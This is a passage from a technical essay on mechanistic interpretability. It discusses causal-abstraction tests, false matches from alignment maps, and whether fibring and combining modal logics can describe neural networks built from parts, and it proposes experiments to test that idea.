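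To do this, we need to locate v among the activations. An alignment map is a one-to-one function that rewrites a layer's activations as new coordinates, some of which represent v. We swap those coordinates, apply the inverse map to recover ordinary activations, and run the rest of the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any one-to-one function, this test is nearly worthless. Any algorithm for a task passes it on any network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

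- We can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if there are infinitely many.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
- The layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each.

A small example shows how the proof works. Two neurons copy the bits p and q, and the network outputs "true" if their sum is above 1.5, so it computes p ∧ q. We will match this network to a roundabout algorithm that also computes p ∧ q. The algorithm sets v to 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise, then outputs "true" if p is 1 and v is 0. Nothing in the network, however, computes whether the bits differ.

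1. Give each input an identity number: 1 for 00, 2 for 01, 3 for 10 and 4 for 11. The map writes this number into both new coordinates, so the activations for 10 become (3, 3).
2. Let the first coordinate stand for v, and read its value from a lookup table. Numbers 1 and 4 mean that v is 0, and numbers 2 and 3 mean that v is 1.
3. Swap v. If the base is 10 and the source is 11, the first coordinate changes from 3 to 4, which gives (4, 3). No input produces this pair by itself, so we can still choose which activations it stands for.
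4. Work out the algorithm's answer. The base gives p = 1 and the source gives v = 0, so the answer is "true". We therefore let (4, 3) stand for the activations (2, 2), whose sum is above 1.5.
5. Do the same for the other eleven mixed pairs, with different activations for each.

| Base | Source | Pair after the swap | Algorithm's answer | Activations we choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | (4, 3) | true | (2, 2) |
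| 11 | 00 | (1, 4) | true | (3, 3) |
| 11 | 01 | (2, 4) | false | (−2, −2) |
| 01 | 11 | (4, 2) | false | (−3, −3) |

The network now passes the test for every swap. But the lookup table compares the bits, and we chose the activations to produce the right answers. The network contributes only the fact that some activations lead to "true" and others to "false". The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. There are always enough identity numbers, because there are more real numbers than inputs.

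The same argument applies to formulas, since v could be the truth value of any part of a formula. d'Avila Garcez and Odense warned that without a principled method, every network represents all possible logical knowledge. The theorem shows that testing by intervention doesn't remove this problem if we are free to decide which activations make a proposition true.

Maps found by ordinary training can have the same effect. Sutter and colleagues studied Pythia language models using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With a flexible non-linear map, they matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to models with random weights, which can't do the task.

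### Ways to rule out a false match

One response is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the match improved roughly as the model's ability did and came close to perfect only at the end of training. However, allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that don't, although it mentions no known case of this in a large pretrained language model.

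In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used the carry in two-digit addition to show that even linear maps can produce false matches. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If a model uses the column method, replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the first answer to 81. They found a linear map that reliably had this effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

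They then examined the two dimensions the map used. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and another, at right angles to it, raised or lowered the answer by ten. The map connected these two directions, although the model apparently does not. Removing both dimensions reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The team could also connect the carry to changes other than ten, which no method of addition would require. In a smaller model, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

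Language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that addition never uses these dimensions. Removal is still a useful check because it tests whether the model needs the proposed variable. A map that merely steers the output will often fail this test. Nikankin and colleagues' experiments have the further advantage of switching off individual neurons, so no trained map could supply the missing computation.

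Another check is to try the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues tested a non-linear map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, the match became poor, as we would expect if the map worked like a lookup table.

We can also prefer short descriptions, if we count the map as well as the formula. The map in the example above needs an entry for every pair of inputs, or about 4.2 million entries for a network with eleven input bits. A linear map to one coordinate needs only one number per neuron. The Pythia results fit this idea, since simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed. But researchers who faced the same problem with probes (classifiers that read information from activations) proposed several measures of complexity and never agreed on one. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra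 node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree exactly under corresponding interventions, but this agreement does not show where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables requires separate evidence. A stricter definition assigns each variable a separate block of the network.

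Sun and Toneva instead treat interpretations as the same if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method compares two networks without describing what either does. It makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the task, then checks whether each network's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 1 if there is no difference and 0 if a network's own variants are always closer.

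On the hand-written programs for checking lists, the average score was 0.43 between sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the task with the two names, Pythia and GPT-2 models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

If the method proves reliable, researchers could extract a theory from a small network and apply it to a larger one with the same interpretation. However, the method requires knowing which components are irrelevant to the task, and a network can have many circuits, each implying a different set of irrelevant components. A high score also doesn't identify the shared interpretation, which researchers must still extract from at least one of the networks.

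## What combining logics could add to interpretability

Sun and Toneva's method could let researchers analyse a small network instead of a large one if both work in the same way. Researchers could also divide the large network into parts, describe each in a suitable logic, and combine the descriptions. This works only if joining networks corresponds to joining logics, and El Harzli and colleagues hope fibring will provide that correspondence. They expect it to help people extract readable rules, use existing theorems about combined logics in verification, and describe graph networks and transformers in one language.

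Their suggested first step is to look for what the fibred formulas for typical inputs have in common. This is unlikely to succeed because the formulas leave out the children's weights. But their broader hopes don't depend on those particular formulas, and a simpler combination of logics already achieves some of what they want.

### Joining a text network to a graph network

Suppose a transformer reads each website user's posts and outputs "yes" if they contain the word "tuba". A graph network then recommends every user who has a friend with a "yes". Let E A mean "A is true at some earlier word" and F A mean "A is true of some friend". At the end of a user's posts, the transformer's formula is E tuba. The graph network's formula is F m, where m is the transformer's output. Substituting E tuba for m gives F E tuba.

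To evaluate this formula for Ana, we go to each of her friends, jump to the end of that friend's posts, and look for an earlier "tuba". The worlds are users in one logic and words in the other. In this kind of combination, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls parameterization, formulas of one logic replace the basic propositions of another. Parameterization is a special case of a generalised form of fibring, and it lets E occur inside F but not the reverse.

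Here we can read the system part by part. If engineers replace the transformer with one that detects drums, only the inner formula changes. The results on fixed-precision transformers and bounded graph networks showed that suitable networks of both kinds have exact formulas in these logics.

We can also reason about the whole with separate procedures for the two parts. Suppose that tubas and drums are the only instruments, and we want to know whether the site could recommend someone whose friends have never mentioned an instrument. This would require F E tuba ∧ ¬F E (tuba ∨ drum) to be true. Kurucz, in *Combining Modal Logics*, outlines a proof about fusions whose method also works here:

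1. Replace the text formulas with new propositions, m for E tuba and i for E (tuba ∨ drum). The formula becomes F m ∧ ¬F i.
2. Use the text logic to find out which combinations of m and i are possible. No text can make m true and i false.
3. Use the graph logic to check whether F m ∧ ¬F i can be true if no friend has m without i. It can't, so the site never makes such a recommendation.

In a fusion, the operators can be nested in either order, so the proof has to alternate between the logics. Kurucz notes that this construction is a special case of fibring, called iterated dovetailing.

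The third step requires the users' posts to be independent of one another. If friends always shared a single feed, F E tuba → E tuba would be true of every user, although neither logic alone contains this principle. We would have to add it as a bridge principle, and the general method would no longer be guaranteed to work.

### When one network sets another's weights

The website's networks form an ordinary chain. In a fibred network, the child's weights can change with every input, so a formula for the child under one setting of its weights is not enough to describe it.

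The earlier network for "x₁ equals x₂" illustrates a sufficient description. Let s mean that the child has its copying weights, r that it returns (1, 1), and x₁ and x₂ that the corresponding input bits are 1.

| Part | Description |
|---|---|
| Child | r ↔ (s ↔ x₂) |
| Fibring function | s ↔ x₁ |
| Root | The answer is "true" exactly when r is true |

Together, these lines imply that the answer is "true" exactly when x₁ ↔ x₂. If we swap the child's two settings, only the second line changes, to s ↔ ¬x₁, and the combined network computes "x₁ differs from x₂". This is close to the standard d'Avila Garcez proposed, that combining the logics of the parts should give the logic of the combined network.

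However, the description uses no modal operators. It works because the first line covers every setting that the fibring function can select. There are only two settings here, but a child with just ten 8-bit weights has 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴. To describe such a child briefly, we would need to find a regularity that holds across its settings as well as its inputs.

### Do the transfer theorems cover fibred networks?

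According to Kontchakov and colleagues, only a few methods of combining modal logics reliably preserve the properties of the components. Fusion is one of them, because it keeps the components independent. In fibred networks, by contrast, one network is meant to influence what another computes.

Kurucz presents a theorem about frames, which are Kripke models without the list of propositions true at each world. Completeness carries over to a fusion if each logic has a suitable class of frames that is closed under renaming the worlds and under disjoint unions, which put frames side by side with no links between them.

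To see why disjoint unions matter, suppose every frame for one logic has exactly two worlds and every frame for the other has exactly three. A fused frame needs a single set of worlds for both relations, so there are no fused frames. If we allow disjoint unions, six worlds can serve as three frames of the first kind and as two of the second.

El Harzli and colleagues prove that their class of models is not empty and is closed under renaming the worlds. They do not prove closure under disjoint unions, which fails for the root's models. For example, the root of the "equals" network can have a model with four worlds, one for each vector of two bits. The disjoint union of this model and a copy of it has two worlds where p₁ and p₂ are both true. Condition C0 assigns the vector (1, 1) to both worlds, but each vector can belong to only one world, so the union is not compatible with any network.

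Whether a child can match a given model can depend on how many inputs it has. A linear child with one input gives either the same output for all inputs or a different output for each, so its worlds are either all related or all unrelated. It therefore can't match a model with two separate pairs of related worlds. A linear child with two inputs can match that model by ignoring its second input.

We could avoid the problem by allowing every model in which the worlds are divided into groups and each world is related to exactly the members of its own group. The logic of these models is S5. Its frames are closed under disjoint unions, so the transfer theorems apply to fusions of S5 logics. But many of the added models do not correspond to any network, so the fused logic cannot prove everything that is true of fibred networks.

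For example, suppose the root has two children with no children of their own, and we add the condition that repaired the correspondence theorem. Then □₁p₁ ↔ □₂p₁ is true at the root's world for every input, because both children's worlds must agree with the same spliced vector. In a fusion of two S5 logics, this formula can be false. Suppose there are two worlds, p₁ is true only at the first, and only the second relation links them. Then, at the first world, □₁p₁ is true and □₂p₁ is false.

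The compatibility conditions therefore act as a bridge principle between the two children. This principle is unusual because it can fail if we replace p₁ with a formula that jumps to a third network. The theorems Kurucz describes are about logics in which a valid formula stays valid under any such replacement, so someone would have to prove completeness and decidability separately for the logic of compatible models.

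Decidability is more valuable for networks that accept graphs or texts of any size than for networks with a fixed number of input bits, where a program can always settle a question by running the network on every input. However, each fibred formula covers only one graph.

Another difficulty is that, in a theory that describes objects and their properties, a statement could be true in every finite model without following from the rules. The rules are meant to hold at every world, and logicians call what follows from such rules their global consequences. Kontchakov and colleagues show that, for one-variable logics without equality, fusions preserve the decidability of global consequence but not the finite model property. If each component's relation can link two different worlds, some statements that do not follow from the rules have only infinite counterexamples. El Harzli and colleagues allow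 only finite models, so extending their approach to a richer language of this kind could exclude those counterexamples.

### The cost of reasoning with a combined logic

Even when decidability carries over, the combined logic can be harder to reason with than its parts. Deciding whether an S5 formula is always true is coNP-complete, about as hard as the same question in propositional logic. Kurucz reports that for a fusion of two or more S5 logics the problem is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder.

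The increase is related to what the logics share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, if they share no connectives, not even "and" or "not", deciding the combined logic is essentially no harder than deciding the harder component. But the combined logic would then have two versions of "and" with no stated connection between them, which is a poor basis for reasoning about how two parts of a network interact.

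El Harzli and colleagues cite a 2015 proof that one fragment of a fibring of two S5 systems is NP-complete, as an example of a complexity result that could help with verification. Because the systems are S5, the result is relevant to models in which relations sort worlds into groups. If the network formulas fell inside this fragment, it would help verification, since programs called SAT solvers often handle large NP-complete problems well.

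However, we can determine whether a network formula is satisfiable without using that result. Each formula consists of copies of φ with boxes in front, where φ lists the vectors that the root accepts. If φ is true for some vector, we can build a fibred S5 model in which φ is true at every world, which makes all the boxed formulas true. If φ is never true, the boxed formulas can't be true either, because every world is related to itself. So the formula is satisfiable exactly when the root accepts some vector of 0s and 1s, which happens when the sum of the root's positive weights and its bias is above zero.

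This calculation is easy because it ignores the children. An engineer would want to know whether this particular network ever accepts an input it should reject, and that depends on the children's weights. To answer this with logic, we need formulas that describe the children. In the "equals" network, for example, accepting an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would require p₁ ∧ ¬p₂ ∧ □(p₁ ∧ p₂) to be true. This contradicts the earlier bridge principle p₁ → (p₂ ↔ □(p₁ ∧ p₂)), so the network never accepts such an input. The reasoning takes one step, but someone first has to extract the bridge principle from the weights.

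### One language for different architectures

El Harzli and colleagues describe fibring as "a unified lens, although non-uniform at this point". Their constructions treat graph networks, attention networks and transformer encoders the same way, by turning each into a tree.

The resulting formulas are hard to compare, though, because the language has a separate modal operator for each layer of each network in the tree. A two-layer graph network and a three-layer one therefore have formulas in different languages, even if they compute the same function. Comparing the formulas would also reveal little beyond the shape of the computation and the last layer's weights.

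El Harzli and colleagues mention an alternative for graph networks. If we consider only graphs whose nodes have at most k neighbours, the network never has to count beyond k, so the results on bounded graph networks give a first-order formula for it. This description is also non-uniform, since each k needs its own formula, but each formula covers infinitely many graphs. It also depends on all the network's weights. Formulas for different networks use the same familiar language, so we can test whether two networks agree on all graphs with at most k neighbours per node by checking whether their formulas are equivalent.

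For comparing architectures, letting worlds stand for parts of the input, as in the website example, seems more promising than letting them stand for activations. Temporal logics for transformers and modal logics for graph networks already do this. Fibring could then connect networks that process different kinds of input, and the formulas would be about words and friends rather than hidden layers.

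None of the talk titles at LogicNN, the July 2026 workshop on logical methods for neural networks, mentions fibring. In the session on translating networks into logic, two of the three titles refer to fuzzy or Łukasiewicz logic and the third to a method for medical AI. One workshop is only weak evidence of what researchers are pursuing.

### Other ways to get from the parts to the whole

Any method that explains a network in pieces needs a rule for putting the explanations together. For an exact explanation of two networks in a chain, the rule is simple. Suppose network A passes its activations to network B, and a map t translates those activations into the variables of an algorithm. Two facts are needed:

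- t(A(x)) = a(x), so A computes step a of the algorithm.
- B(h) = b(t(h)) for every h that A can produce, so B computes step b from the same variables.

It follows that B(A(x)) = b(a(x)), so the chain computes the whole algorithm. Causal abstraction also requires the network and the algorithm to agree when researchers change the intermediate variables, so the second fact must hold for the changed activations too.

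The same map t has to work for both A and B. If two teams use different maps to locate a variable, one in A's activations and the other in B's, each may be right about its own network. Their combined explanation could still be false, because B may not read the direction that A uses. The experiment on carrying digits during addition found a problem of this kind inside a single model.

Approximate explanations are harder to combine. Suppose a formula for B is correct on 99% of test inputs, but A only sends B inputs from a particular 2% of them. If all the formula's errors are in that 2%, it is wrong half the time in the combined network. The error bound for the tweet-classifying circuits avoids this problem because it uses each block's failure rate on the states that block is supposed to receive.

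El Harzli and colleagues also see a similarity between fibring and circuit tracing, which breaks a language model's computation into steps. The experiment on state capitals gave causal evidence about one such step for one prompt, but it didn't show how that step would combine with others in a different prompt. By contrast, the repaired fibring theorem covers every input of a given network, but its formula doesn't identify what any of the children compute.

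### An experiment that could show a benefit

An experiment could test whether combined formulas predict a network better than formulas extracted from the whole network at once. Suppose network A and network B each read ten bits, and B has two possible settings of its weights. There are 2²⁰ combined inputs, or about a million, so researchers could check every prediction. The experiment could go as follows:

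1. Train A on one task and B's two settings on two others.
2. Extract a formula from A and one from each setting of B, without running the networks together.
3. Join the networks with a known fibring function, which gives B its first setting when A outputs 1 and its second when A outputs 0.
4. Combine the formulas as (A ∧ B₁) ∨ (¬A ∧ B₂).
5. Extract another formula directly from the joined network, using the same total number of queries.
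6. Compare the two formulas' fidelity on inputs that neither extraction used.

The component formulas should be approximate. If they were exact, the combined formula would be exact too, and the experiment would only confirm that substitution works. If each is wrong on 5% of all its possible inputs, the combined formula is wrong on at most 10%, because A's bits and B's bits vary independently. Direct extraction would then need a fidelity above 90% to do better than the combined formula, and even that might not be enough.

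The benefit might be clearer when engineers replace one of the parts. With ten versions of A and ten of B, researchers could analyse 20 networks and write formulas for all 100 combinations, whereas direct extraction would require 100 analyses. In a harder version of the experiment, A could supply some of B's input. B's formula might then become much less accurate, because B would receive a different mix of inputs from the one used to extract the formula.

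Success in this experiment would support reading networks in parts, but not fibring in particular, because the combined formula is in plain propositional logic. A test of fibring should use parts that need different logics, as the text and graph networks do, and include questions that mix those logics, such as whether the site can recommend a user whose friends have never mentioned an instrument.

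These experiments all begin with separate networks, whereas a trained model is a single network. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly distinguishes splicing, which builds a new logic from known ones, from splitting, which breaks a given logic into simpler factors. Most methods for combining logics, including fibring, are mainly designed for splicing. Someone who splits a logic also has to check whether the factors are enough to recover it or whether bridge principles are missing.

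Researchers could test splitting by training the joined network further as a single system. If the original formulas still predicted its behaviour, the boundary between A and B would have remained intact. If they didn't, researchers would have to look for new parts and could no longer assume that the fibring function they wrote describes how those parts interact.
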